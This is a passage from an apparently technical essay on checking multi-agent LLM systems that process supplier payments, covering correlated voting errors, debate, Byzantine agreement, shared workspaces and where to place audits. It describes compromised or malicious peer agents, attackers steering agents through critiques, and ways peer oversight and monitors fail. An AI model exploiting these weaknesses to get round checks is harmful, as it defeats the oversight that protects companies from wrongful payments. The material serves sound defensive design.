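| Voting | The same, with the votes hidden until the last one is in | A majority, by voting no | The count decides |
| Debate | Every peer's answer and reasons, round after round | Nobody, unless the tool requires consensus | The peers converge, a judge decides, or the rounds run out |
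| Agreement before writing | A proposed entry and its source | Enough peers to deny the entry a quorum | The entry stays out, or goes in marked as disputed |

A designer has to decide what goes in the last column before the system goes live. Debate has no natural end, and if the tool pays anyway once the rounds run out, the debate can't stop a payment. Each peer should also submit its verdict before it can see any other. If the order agent reads the supplier agent's approval before it looks at the draft, it may just repeat that approval.

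### What nine votes are worth

Suppose nine agents vote on whether a payment is correct, and each errs in 20% of cases, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if at least five of them err on the same payment, which happens with probability

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,0.2^k\,0.8^{9-k}\approx 0.0196$$

Nine mediocre checkers thus reduce the error rate to about 2.0%. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem: a larger jury is more reliable if its voters err independently and are right more often than not.

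Agents that all read the same invoice do not err independently, though. Suppose that in 10% of cases a shared failure, such as a bad scan, raises each voter's error rate to 80%. The majority is wrong in 98.0% of those cases, and the overall rate becomes

$$0.9\times 0.0196+0.1\times 0.9804\approx 0.116$$

| Voters | Wrong majority, independent errors | Wrong majority, with the shared failure |
|---|---|---|
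| 1 | 20.0% | 26.0% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 18.3% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 14.6% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 11.6% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 10.0% |

With more voters, the majority is more likely to pick whatever most voters tend to believe. That answer is right in the ordinary cases and wrong in the bad ones, so the error rate can't fall below 10% however many voters the company adds. The rate rises from 2.0% to 11.6% partly because the voters are worse on average, each now erring 26% of the time. But nine independent voters with that error rate would give a wrong majority in only 5.7% of cases. The other half of the 11.6% occurs because the voters' errors fall on the same payments.

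The company can lower this total by making the shared failure rarer or by weakening its effect on each voter. Halving the failure's frequency from 10% of cases to 5% lowers the total to 6.8%. If the bad scan raised each voter's error rate only to 40%, most voters would still be right, the total would be 4.4%, and adding voters would help again.

### How alike the errors of different models are

The average correlation between voters' errors, $\rho$, gives a rough idea of how much a vote is worth. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes among $N$ voters, each right with probability $p$:

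$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar X)=\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\big(1+(N-1)\rho\big)$$

Without correlation, the variance shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows. With correlation, it never falls below $p(1-p)\rho$. The number of independent votes that would have the same variance is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

In the example above, $\rho$ is about 0.17, and the nine votes are worth 3.8 independent ones.

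Real models may do worse. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The test had 1,000 sentence pairs, and the majority view of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs and the best single model on 71.8%, whereas a simulation of independent voters with the same error patterns reached about 94%. On a second set of sentences, the panel did clearly worse than its best member (77.7% against 84.2%). The last four judges together added only 0.22 of an independent vote. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall, even with access to the correct answers.

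These figures may be too pessimistic for a company checking payments. Annotators had medium or high disagreement on two-thirds of the sentence pairs, so a judge marked wrong sometimes agreed with a large minority of them. Invoice amounts are far less ambiguous. The judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also no longer the newest models, but newer models may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are substantially more correlated among accurate models and among models that share a developer or base architecture.

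*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) models the dependence as a normally distributed factor common to all voters and derives the error rate of an unlimited number of them. For voters with accuracy $\alpha$ above one half, it is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an accuracy of 80% and a correlation of 0.4, the limit is about 9%. (Here $\rho$ measures the correlation of the underlying factor, so Kohli's 0.39 can't go straight into the formula.)

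### Different models, prompts and sources

Models from the same developer make more similar errors, so mixing developers should help somewhat. But a company can't count on a large gain, since the models from seven developers in Kohli's panel were worth only about two independent votes. Before paying for a mixed panel, a company should run the candidate models on its own past cases and count how often they fail on the same ones.

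The evidence for varying prompts is weaker still. In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) had one model attempt each of 50 olympiad mathematics problems eight times and took a weighted majority vote. With the same prompt for every attempt, the system solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs. In one run each of three mixes that replaced some of the prompts with other strategies, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, it solved 40, 40 and 38. The baseline varied with a standard deviation of 1.7, so these single runs show no effect in either direction, although Nitarach concludes that more diversity means worse performance. With a smaller model, the system solved eight fewer problems.

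The calculation doesn't support Nitarach's explanation of the result, which is that the attempts' errors were already slightly negatively correlated and so left nothing for diverse prompts to fix. For a problem that $v$ of $N$ attempts got right, Nitarach estimates the correlation using an accuracy of $v/N$ taken from the same attempts. The formula then gives $-1/(N-1)$ for every possible $v$, which is $-0.143$ for eight attempts and $-0.5$ for three, the same values the study reports. The calculation also leaves out every problem that all attempts got wrong, which is where a shared failure would show up.

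The theoretical case for giving voters different sources is stronger than the case for giving them different prompts. Suppose the nine voters are split into three groups of three, and each group relies on a different source: the invoice, the supplier register, or a phone call to the supplier. If each source fails in 10% of cases, independently of the others, and a failure affects its group as before, the rate of wrong majorities falls from 11.6% to 8.9%. This gain is modest, but adding voters can now lower the rate towards 2.8% instead of 10%, because voters as a whole tend towards the wrong answer only when at least two sources fail together.

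This is a calculation that neither Kohli nor Nitarach tested, since their models all worked from the same text. The assumption that the sources fail independently also needs checking. If someone copied the register entry from an earlier forged invoice, the register is not an independent source.

A model's memory is also a poor check on another model's claims. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) had 15 models answer legal questions without internet access, and only about half of the legal norms they cited were correct. A peer can catch such errors by opening the statute, but confirming a citation from memory adds little.

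### Debate and challengers

In a debate, agents see each other's answers and reasons and can change their minds. A single agent that knows the decisive fact can persuade eight that don't, which it could never do in a vote, but an agent that is confidently wrong can also persuade eight that were right. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, three agents debating for three rounds did about as well overall as a single agent.

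*Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks* (Gao, 2026) offers related evidence on current models, using three sizes each of GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5. In the first task, four agents each held one private fact about next week's workload and estimated, over ten rounds, how many workers each of three roles would need. In the second, six agents held overlapping facts. Two of these facts described the same contract in different units, and one contract had been added and then cancelled. These tasks were not strictly debates, because no agent argued for a side or was told to agree. Gao counted a group as accurate if its median estimate was within one worker of the right answer for every role, and as agreeing if its members' estimates were within one worker of each other.

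| Task and what agents sent | Accurate | Agreed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate facts, estimates with reasons | 92.1% | 92.9% | 91.7% |
| Separate facts, estimates only | 3.3% | 8.8% | 3.3% |
| Overlapping facts, estimates with reasons | 68.3% | 41.7% | 38.3% |
| Overlapping facts, estimates only | 0.8% | 15.8% | 0.4% |

Each row covers 240 runs. Agents that sent only numbers almost never found the answer, even though each number reflected a private fact. In the second task, agreement was also a much better sign of a right answer when agents gave reasons. Of the 100 groups that agreed after giving reasons, 92 were right, compared with one of the 38 that agreed after sending only numbers. A payment system that passes only "approve" or "reject" between its peers is closer to the numbers-only condition.

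Giving reasons was not enough to bring every model to accurate agreement. In the task with overlapping facts, groups of Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5 were accurate and in agreement in 78 of 80 runs, while groups of the other four models were in 14 of 160. Further discussion can also undo a correct result. Of the 193 groups that were accurate at some point in this task, 37 lost the right answer at least once, though some recovered it. Gao used only eight versions of each task and requested low reasoning effort, so these rates may not carry over to other work.

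A debate can also include a challenger, an agent told to look for faults in the others' proposals. Gao's groups had none, but an experiment on agreement suggests that general suspicion can make groups less likely to agree. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) told some groups that malicious peers might be present when there were none. Groups of Qwen3-14B, a small open model, reached a valid agreement in 59.1% of runs with the warning and 75.4% without it. Neither experiment measured how many real errors a dedicated challenger catches, so a company that adds one has to test it with planted errors, like any other checker.

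A challenger also needs limits. Wibowo and Polyzos point out that weaker models write poor critiques, and that an attacker can use criticism to steer an agent, for example by telling it that a plan is too cautious. In the payment system, the challenger could be allowed to hold a draft but not to rewrite it. Each objection would have to name the claim it disputes and the document that would settle the matter. "The account number differs from the register" gives the other agents something to check, unlike "this payment looks suspicious".

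### Agreement when a peer may lie

A compromised peer can tell different peers different things. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) asked when the honest members of a group can agree despite this. In their problem, one node sends an order to the others. A solution must ensure that all honest receivers act on the same order and that, if the sender is honest, they act on the order it gave.

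With three nodes and unsigned messages, a single liar makes it impossible to guarantee agreement. Suppose an orchestrator sends "pay" to the order agent, and the supplier agent then reports that the orchestrator told it "hold". The order agent cannot tell whether the supplier agent is lying or the orchestrator gave two different orders. If the supplier agent is lying, the order agent must obey the honest orchestrator and pay. Since it cannot tell the two cases apart, it must pay in both. By the same reasoning, an honest supplier agent that received "hold" must hold. So if the orchestrator is the liar, the two honest agents do opposite things.

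A fourth node solves the problem. The three receivers tell each other what they received, and each takes the majority. If the orchestrator is honest and one receiver lies, each honest receiver has two true reports against one false one. If the orchestrator lies, all three receivers are honest, so they end up with the same three reports and reach the same result. In general, a group needs at least $3f+1$ nodes to cope with $f$ faulty ones.

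With signed messages, a liar can no longer misreport what another node sent. If the orchestrator signs "pay" for one agent and "hold" for the other, the two agents exchange the signed orders and both see the contradiction. Three nodes are then enough to tolerate one liar, and Lamport and colleagues prove that unforgeable signatures make the problem solvable for any number of nodes and any number of liars among them.

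The same numbers appear in systems where a quorum decides. With $3f+1$ nodes and a quorum of $2f+1$, any two quorums share at least $f+1$ nodes, so at least one honest node is in both and won't sign contradictory decisions. For $f=1$, a quorum is three signatures out of four. The two-of-three quorum in the payment example doesn't have this property. A compromised order agent could sign one draft with the invoice agent and a different draft with the supplier agent, and both drafts would have two valid signatures. The payment tool can prevent a double payment by accepting only one draft per invoice, but the company then relies on the tool as a trusted centre.

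Meeting both conditions does not guarantee a correct decision. Lamport and colleagues state that a faulty input device may provide meaningless values, and that their algorithms only ensure that all processors use the same ones. For important inputs, they recommend several separate devices, such as redundant radars in a missile defence system. Four honest agents that all read the same forged invoice can meet both conditions and still approve the payment.

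Their approach to reliable computing also assumes that working processors produce the same output from the same input, which language models often don't. The proofs hold only if honest nodes follow the algorithm exactly. Berdoz and colleagues tested how well agents reach agreement when guided only by a prompt. Each agent started with a number between 0 and 50, and the group had up to 50 rounds to settle on one of the starting numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer one number over another. Across two sizes of Qwen3, only 41.6% of the runs without malicious agents ended in valid agreement, and the rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16.

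When Berdoz and colleagues added one to four malicious agents to eight honest ones, valid agreement became even rarer. The groups mostly ran out of time without agreeing on any number, and hardly ever agreed on a wrong one. This happened even though the malicious agents could not send different messages to different agents, which is what makes the classical problem hard. For a payment, a stall is better than a wrong transfer, but an attacker who can cause stalls can stop a company from paying its suppliers.

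The models in this experiment had 8 and 14 billion parameters, and Gao's results with newer models suggest that strong agents converge much more readily when they can share reasons. Even so, having agents negotiate the end of a vote offers little benefit. Each agent can submit a signed verdict to an ordinary program, which counts the verdicts, applies the quorum and passes the case to a person after a deadline.

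### Shared workspaces

Agents can also coordinate through a workspace that they all read and write to. This saves messages, but it can also cause a shared failure, because the other agents may rely on one agent's error. Suppose the invoice agent writes "bank account confirmed" in the workspace, based only on a statement in the invoice. The order and supplier agents read the entry and check other things instead of the account. All three then sign based on one sentence in a forged document.

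*Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents DELM, a coding system with no main agent or central reviewer. Agents take tasks from a queue and publish their findings in a log that they can add to but not edit. A FACT entry records a finding with its scope and evidence, and a FAIL entry records an approach or result that turned out to be wrong. An agent that finds a defect in a peer's work adds a FAIL entry describing the conditions under which the defect occurs. The entry stays open until someone addresses it, and agents have instructions to resolve every relevant one before they submit.

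On ten long tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, two GPT-6 Astra agents solved 85.0%, compared with 71.7% for a single agent, and two Claude Opus 5.5 agents solved 93.3%, compared with 81.7% for a single agent. With four agents, the rates dropped to 81.7% and 89.2%. Mao and colleagues attribute the drop to each agent building less of its own solution, which makes integration errors more likely and means a defect in one shared result can affect several submissions. This explanation is plausible, but the drop is small compared with the variation between runs, and on a second benchmark four Claude Opus 5.5 agents did slightly better than two.

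The agents clearly relied heavily on each other. In 720 agent runs they imported shared files 5,237 times, and in 80.3% of the runs an agent later imported a revised version of a file it already had. Corrections evidently reach the agents that need them. An undetected error would spread the same way, but Mao and colleagues did not plant errors to measure how far they would spread.

In DELM, agents can publish useful results to the log without running new checks. Any checking happens when an agent uses a result or prepares to submit. *Proxifield* (2026) describes a variant that verifies each report before admitting it. In every round, each agent makes five model calls: one to write a report, two to compress it, one to verify that the compressed text is faithful, and one to act. Four agents therefore make 20 calls a round, compared with 16 without verification.

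A faithfulness check of this kind catches an agent that misreports what it saw, but not one that accurately reports a forged invoice, because the check treats the agent's own observation as authoritative. To catch the forgery, a second peer has to check the invoice against an independent source before other agents can rely on the entry. The message layer that Xie and colleagues tested also relied on a separate record.

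Checking every entry this way would be slow, so the company could check only the entries that a payment depends on. The invoice agent would write "the invoice gives this account number", which is true even if the invoice is a forgery. Only the supplier agent could mark the entry as "confirmed", after looking in the register. The payment tool would refuse any draft that relies on an unconfirmed entry. Each entry would also list the entries it relies on, so that if one turns out to be false, the agents can find everything that depends on it.

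### Signs of failing peer oversight

Fast unanimity is the easiest sign to misread because it looks like success. If the nine voters in the first example erred independently, a unanimous verdict would be wrong about four times in a million. With the shared failure, 10% of unanimous verdicts are wrong, which is hardly better than the 11.6% error rate for all verdicts. Kohli found nearly the same rate in practice. All nine judges agreed on 319 sentence pairs, and they were wrong on 9% of them.

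A company can check how the peers came to agree unanimously. If they had already agreed in their hidden first verdicts, and the logs show that each peer opened the purchase order or the register, their agreement is some evidence that the verdict is right. If they disagreed at first and then all adopted one peer's view within a round, somebody should find out whether a new fact or mere repetition persuaded them.

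If three approvals use the same phrases, cite the same summary or repeat the same misspelled supplier name, their reasons were probably copied from one reading of the invoice. The company can test this by rerunning the later reviews without the first peer's explanation. If the verdicts change, or the reviewers can no longer give a reason, the later approvals added little to the first.

The last sign is objections that nobody acts on. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error from the system's working state.

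These numbers are uncertain because a language model did the annotation. The sample also contains only failures, so the study can't show how often an objection prevents one. Many of the runs came from systems with an orchestrator or manager, so ignored evidence is not only a problem of peer oversight. Peers are more prone to it, however, because without a coordinator no particular agent has to answer an objection.

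An objection should therefore have a consequence and an agent or person responsible for resolving it. In the payment system, an objection from the order agent would put a hold on the draft, and the tool would not pay until the hold was lifted. The invoice agent would have to answer the objection with a document, and the order agent or a person would then lift the hold. The company can count how many objections led to a change in the draft, how many a peer answered with evidence, and how many expired. If most expire, the peers' criticism is having little effect on payments.

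## Deciding where and when to check

The company also has to decide when to check, whether it uses one verifier or several peers. It can check only the finished payment draft, every agent's output, a few chosen outputs, or each action that can't be undone. Late checks can force the agents to redo a lot of work, while frequent checks use more model calls, add delay and raise more false alarms.

| When the check happens | What it can catch | Checks per payment | What the agents redo after a rejection |
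|---|---|---|---|
| On the final draft only | Errors still visible in the draft | 1 | Up to all four steps |
| After every step | Errors in each output, before another agent relies on it | 4 | Usually one step |
| At chosen points | Errors made since the previous check | 2 or 3 | The steps since the previous check |
| Before each irreversible action | Errors that would make that action wrong | 1 per action | The steps since the previous check |

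A check on the final draft also comes before the transfer, so in the simplest payment system the first and last options are the same. They differ when an agent can do something irreversible before the final draft is checked. For example, if the supplier agent emails the supplier to promise a payment date, nobody can recall that email, and a check on the final draft comes too late to stop it.

### How much work a late check wastes

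When a check rejects some work, the agents return to the last approved output and redo everything after it, which engineers call a rollback. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, calculate what this costs. Suppose a task has $n$ steps, each of which costs one unit and goes wrong with probability $p$. A perfect verifier checks the work after every $k$ steps, at a cost of $c$ per check. A stretch of $k$ steps is free of errors with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the agents need $1/(1-p)^k$ attempts at it on average. Each attempt costs $k+c$ and there are $n/k$ stretches, which gives an expected cost of

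$$T(k)=\frac{n}{k}\cdot\frac{k+c}{(1-p)^k}$$

For the payment system, with four steps and an error rate of 10%, the costs are as follows.

| Cost of one check | After every step | After every second step | Only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 of a step | 4.7 | 5.1 | 6.2 |
| 1 step | 8.9 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| 4 steps | 22.2 | 14.8 | 12.2 |

A program that compares two account numbers takes almost no compute, so it should run after every step. A check that takes as much compute as four steps should run only at the end, even though the agents then have to redo the whole payment more often. When errors are rare and checks take fairly little compute, the best interval between checks is roughly $\sqrt{c/p}$ steps, where $c$ is the compute for one check, measured in steps, and $p$ is the chance of an error at each step.

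Zhao and colleagues tested the formula on GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 arithmetic steps, where the model got about 4.9% of steps wrong. When they counted a check as equal to 1, 4 or 16 steps of work, the intervals that required the least total work, among those they tried, were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as the formula predicted. In a separate test on 100 new chains, checking every four steps required the least work of the policies that met their reliability target, and only one chain failed. A program checked the steps without error, which is seldom possible outside arithmetic.

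They also derive the error rate for an imperfect verifier. If it catches 75% of errors and never rejects correct work, 2.7% of the outputs it accepts are wrong, and 10.4% of payments with four such outputs go wrong. This is slightly more than the 9.6% from the simpler detection-rate formula, because an agent that redoes a rejected part can get it wrong again. A second check of every output would reduce the share of payments that go wrong to 2.7%, but only if the two checks miss different errors. Running the same model twice on the same invoice probably won't achieve that.

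The cost formula assumes that the agents can always redo the work. They can't redo a transfer, so it needs a check beforehand, whatever the formula's result.

### One final check or one after every step

*Where Should Control Reside in Multi-Agent Language-Model Systems?* (Caldeira and Sinha Banerjee, 2025) compares centralised, distributed and hybrid checking in a small experiment. Three agents answered 50 questions from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia articles. One agent classified the question, the next retrieved information and answered, and the last summarised the answer. The centralised version had a single check on the final answer. In the distributed version, each agent checked its own output and tried again if the output failed. The hybrid version skipped some checks when confidence in the retrieved information was high.

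| Version | Seconds per question | Transparency | Task completion | Answer relevancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 22.0 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Distributed | 102.4 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Hybrid | 20.9 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.95 |

The distributed version took almost five times as long and completed nearly the same share of the tasks. But its agents only checked themselves, so the experiment did not test peer review. With 50 questions, the small differences in task completion could easily be due to chance. Caldeira and Sinha Banerjee also did not plant any errors, so they could not measure how many each version catches.

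The higher transparency score is hard to interpret. A language model based it on how clearly the agents explained their reasoning, but an investigator might still be unable to find the cause of a failure. The same evaluation software also performed both the checks during the run and the final scoring, so the distributed agents could retry until they met criteria much like those used to score them.

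Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, argue that late checks also catch fewer errors, because later agents turn a plain figure into calculations and then into prose. They planted 346 wrong figures in the output of the first of four agents that together wrote financial reports. GPT-4o, judging without the source documents, flagged 72.0% of them in the first agent's output but only 50.9% in the final report. Part of this decline probably occurred because some of the wrong figures were no longer in the final report to be flagged. When Singh and Pawar ran the agents on a different model without any checks, only 60.7% of the wrong figures survived into the final report.

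They then added a program that compared the agents' figures with reference values. Running it after every handover cut the share of wrong figures in the final report from 60.7% to 16.2%, but the share was still 58.4% when it ran only at the end. The final check could only flag errors, not send the report back, so it could not reduce their number. A final check that can reject the work might do far better.

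The first of the three checks caught 75.4% of the planted errors, and the other two together added only 1.5 percentage points. Singh and Pawar conclude that a company should invest in the first handover before the others. Their design favours this conclusion, because every error started with the first agent and the later checks had few left to find. For example, the third check caught only 10.7% of the original errors, but only 24.6% were still present at that stage.

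The program gave only one false alarm in 266 interventions. But in 87 of them, the next agent dropped the wrong figure without replacing it with the right one. A rejection should therefore include the correct value and its source whenever the checker has them.

False alarms were a much bigger problem in *Maat* (Elina, 2026), which studies a rule-based gate that compares every handover with a written contract. In one demonstration, the gate stops an invoice with a 40% discount because the contract allows only 10%. Elina tested the gate on six simulated business workflows and reviewed all 94 of its halts, of which 35 were false alarms. When the runs that ended in a false alarm are excluded, five workflows scored 8% to 29% higher with the gate than without it. If those runs count as failures, four of the six did worse with the gate. The first published version reported improvements in all six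 because the scoring in several workflows gave full credit for any early halt.

The gate also saved money in some workflows, since the company doesn't pay to run the remaining agents after a justified halt at the second. But every additional check can also stop correct work. If each check wrongly rejects 5% of correct outputs, independently of the others, a correct payment that passes through four checks has an 18.5% chance of at least one false alarm.

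### Which votes to check

A company that lets its agents vote may want to send only some verdicts to a more expensive verifier. An obvious rule is to check the close votes. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) examines this rule for nine voters who sometimes suffer a shared failure. Without verification, 11.6% of majority verdicts are wrong, as in the calculation for nine votes on a payment. The verifier replaces the majority's verdict with its own and errs in 2% of cases, whether or not there is a shared failure. The paper calculates every result exactly from the 512 possible combinations of votes, without running any language models.

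Checking every 5–4 and 6–3 vote covers 26% of cases and reduces the error rate to 7.93%, compared with 9.06% when the same share of cases is checked at random. This advantage depends on how often voters err during a shared failure. These figures assume that a voter errs 80% of the time during one. If voters err 90% of the time, checking close votes gives an error rate of 9.98%, which is worse than the 9.41% from random checks.

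The reason becomes clear from how often the majority is wrong at each vote count, which follows from their formulas.

| Vote | Majority wrong, voters err 80% of the time in a failure | Majority wrong, voters err 90% of the time in a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 26.0% | 20.8% |
| 6–3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| 7–2 | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| 8–1 | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| 9–0 | 10.0% | 24.3% |

When a bad scan misleads each voter 90% of the time, the vote is 8–1 or 9–0 for the wrong answer in 77% of the affected cases. These verdicts look certain, so a rule that sends only close votes to the verifier misses them. Under that rule, the verifier checks 26% of ordinary cases but only 5% of those with a shared failure, where the company needs it most.

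Krishnamaneni and Kurni instead rank the checks by how much each is expected to reduce the error. For votes with margin $m$, the expected reduction is

$$\Delta(m)=e(m)-v(m)$$

where $e(m)$ is the majority's error rate at that margin and $v(m)$ the verifier's. With the more severe failure and the same number of checks, this ranking brings the error rate down to 6.73%. It checks all the unanimous verdicts first, then all the 5–4 verdicts, and uses the few remaining checks on 8–1 verdicts. With the milder failure, close votes come first in the ranking, so the result is the same 7.93% as before.

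All this requires a verifier that doesn't fail for the same reasons as the voters. If the verifier always errs when they do, for example because it reads the same forged invoice, checking every case gives an error rate of 11.8%, slightly worse than not checking at all. The company also has to know $e(m)$ and $v(m)$, which it can only estimate from cases where it later learned the right answer. Those cases have to include some with unanimous verdicts, or the company will never find out how often unanimous verdicts are wrong.

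### Choosing audit points while the agents work

Votes help decide which payments to check. To decide which step to check, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Sherlock*, planted faults in more than 100 workflows and measured how much each fault damaged the final result. Faults in the last step did the most harm, because no later agent could correct them. Faults in the first step did the second most. Among the steps in between, those that combined many inputs were the most vulnerable. Ro, Qiu and colleagues would therefore use a limited budget to check the last step, then the first, and then the steps with the most inputs.

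Their order conflicts with Singh and Pawar's advice to start with the first handover, and it is probably the better guide because Ro and colleagues planted faults at every step. They also found good reason to check selectively, since a single verifier increased the cost of a step by up to 53 times and its duration by up to 29 times, depending on the task and the method.

Their system reduces the delay by letting later agents continue while a check is running. If the verifier substantially changes an output, the system rolls back the steps that relied on the original version. This shortened the workflows by up to 48.7%. In the payment system, the payment agent could prepare its draft while someone checks the bank account, as long as the payment tool waits for the result.

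Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BRA-Audit*, choose the points to check again before every round of work. Their system records which outputs depend on which others and gives each output $u$ the weight

$$w(u)=\text{gap}(u)\times\big(1+D(u)\big)$$

Here $\text{gap}(u)$ grows with the number of rounds since an auditor last checked the agent that produced $u$, and $D(u)$ is the number of later outputs that depend on $u$. The exposure of an output is its own weight plus the weights of all the outputs it relies on, going back only as far as the last audit point. The system adds up the exposure of all outputs and picks the audit point that would reduce the total most. It then recalculates and picks again until it has used up the budget.

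In the payment chain, with a gap of one round for every agent, the first choice works out as follows.

| Output to audit | Weight | Exposure | Later outputs | Reduction in total exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice | 4 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Order | 3 | 7 | 2 | 14 |
| Supplier | 2 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Payment draft | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Auditing the order agent's output would cut the exposure of the two later outputs by 7 each, so it comes first. If the supplier agent's gap had grown to five rounds, its weight would be 10 instead of 2, and auditing it would reduce exposure by 17 instead of 9, so it would come before the order agent.

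The payment draft scores zero because no other output depends on it, although checking it is the last chance to stop the transfer. The score measures how far an error can spread but does not account for how much damage an action does. BRA-Audit compensates by always auditing the agent that produces the final result. A company would still have to add a gate before every other irreversible action.

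At each audit point, the auditor reads everything the output relies on, back to the last approved outputs. If it finds nothing wrong, the output becomes a trusted starting point for the rest of the round. Otherwise the system blocks the affected messages, rolls back that stretch of work, then reruns and re-audits it.

Wang and colleagues tested this with 20% of the agents trying to make the task fail. On AgentsNet, a set of coordination tasks, the attack reduced the average score from 0.816 to 0.441, and BRA-Audit brought it back to 0.821 using 54,500 tokens. Two other methods scored slightly higher but used more tokens. Having peers inspect every interaction scored 0.836 with 65,800 tokens, and a debate scored 0.866 with 76,100.

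On 150 reasoning questions, they also varied the share of candidate outputs that the system audits. The false alarms in the last column come from separate runs without an attack.

| Share audited | Score | Audit tokens | Rollback tokens | Total tokens | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.760 | 740 | 2,840 | 6,900 | 0% |
| 40% | 0.860 | 2,090 | 1,810 | 8,180 | 4.7% |
| 60% | 0.873 | 3,910 | 1,350 | 9,570 | not reported |
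| 100% | 0.893 | 5,570 | 940 | 11,310 | 12.0% |

More audits mean less work to roll back, but they always add more work than they save. The number of audits mattered more than their placement. Randomly auditing 40% of the outputs scored 0.820, which is worse than the 0.860 with BRA-Audit's placement but much better than the 0.760 with half as many well-placed audits. The main comparison doesn't include auditing only the final output, so it doesn't show how much a company would gain over that option, which needs fewer audits. The gain would be smaller in a system where far fewer than one in five agents work against the task.

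### Corrections that arrive late

A check takes time, and the agents may have changed their work before the result arrives. *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) studies when late corrections make matters worse. The paper first appeared as *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief*, but a September 2026 revision has a more cautious title and weaker claims.

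In the simplest version of the model, the agents share a numerical estimate whose error in round $t$ is $x_t$. In every round, a verifier subtracts a fraction $\beta$ of the error that it saw $\delta$ rounds earlier:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\beta x_{t-\delta}$$

The estimate settles on the true value only if

$$0<\beta<2\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi}{4\delta+2}\right)$$

The upper limit on correction strength is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one round, 0.62 with two rounds and 0.28 with five, so a slower verifier has to correct more gently.

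Suppose the agents' forecast of next month's payments has been €1,000 too high for several rounds, and each round the verifier subtracts the full error measured two rounds earlier. The first correction makes the forecast right, but the verifier is still using old errors, so it subtracts another €1,000 in each of the next two rounds. Over seven rounds, the errors in euros are 0, −1,000, −2,000, −2,000, −1,000, 1,000 and 3,000, and the swings keep growing. If the verifier subtracted only half of the old error each time, the swings would shrink away.

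The limit is exact for this linear model, but the evidence that language models behave this way is weak. In one experiment, Itkin told agents based on six models to follow suggestions from a program that applied the rule with $\beta=0.5$. With a delay of five rounds, 58% to 100% of the runs overshot the true value in both directions, compared with at most 4% without a delay. This confirms that agents can pass on an oscillation that a program feeds them, but not that ordinary fact-checking produces one.

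A larger experiment with 400 factual questions compared immediate verification with verification delayed by five rounds. The results were inconclusive about whether the delay made the agents' errors fluctuate more or less, mainly because the agents often declined to answer.

Itkin also asks which agents should get a corrector, a source of verified evidence that pulls their beliefs towards the truth. The proposed method adds correctors one at a time, placing each where it most reduces a measure of how far random disturbances can move the network's beliefs. In a simulated network of three linked groups of five agents, placing eight correctors this way lowered the measure from 9.1 to 2.3, compared with 2.5 for random placement and 2.9 for choosing the agents with the most links.

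The method always achieves at least 63% of the best possible reduction, but only on the chosen measure. Nobody has tested the placement with language models. For now, the result is mainly a reason not to give all the correctors to the best-connected agents.

A payment check usually compares a claim with a document, so it is much less prone to these swings than a repeated numerical adjustment. A late correction can still do harm if it refers to an old draft, so each correction should be labeled with the draft version it applies to. If the order agent has changed the amount since that version, it should check the purchase order again before applying the correction.

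### Spending a fixed checking budget

Suppose the company makes 1,000 payments a month and can afford 250 expensive checks, in which an employee calls the supplier at the number in the company's register. The company should first list every action that nobody can undo, such as the transfer and any email to the supplier, and put a gate in front of each. Programs can do the cheap checks at these gates for every payment, for instance by comparing the amount with the purchase order and the account with the register. These checks cost so little that they can also run after every step, provided the company has tested them for false alarms.

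The company then divides the payments into groups and estimates how much one phone call would save in each. If a group's error rate is $e$ without the call and $v$ with it, an error costs $L$ on average, and a call costs $c$, the groups should be ranked by

$$\frac{(e-v)L}{c}$$

This extends Krishnamaneni and Kurni's ranking to errors and checks with different costs. The figures below are invented, and every call costs the same.

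| Group | Payments | Error rate without a call | Error rate with a call | Average loss per error | Expected saving per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New or changed bank account | 40 | 5% | 0.5% | €12,400 | €558 |
| Unanimous approval, large amount | 160 | 1% | 0.2% | €25,000 | €200 |
| Split vote | 100 | 8% | 2% | €3,000 | €180 |
| Unanimous approval, small amount | 700 | 1% | 0.2% | €1,500 | €12 |

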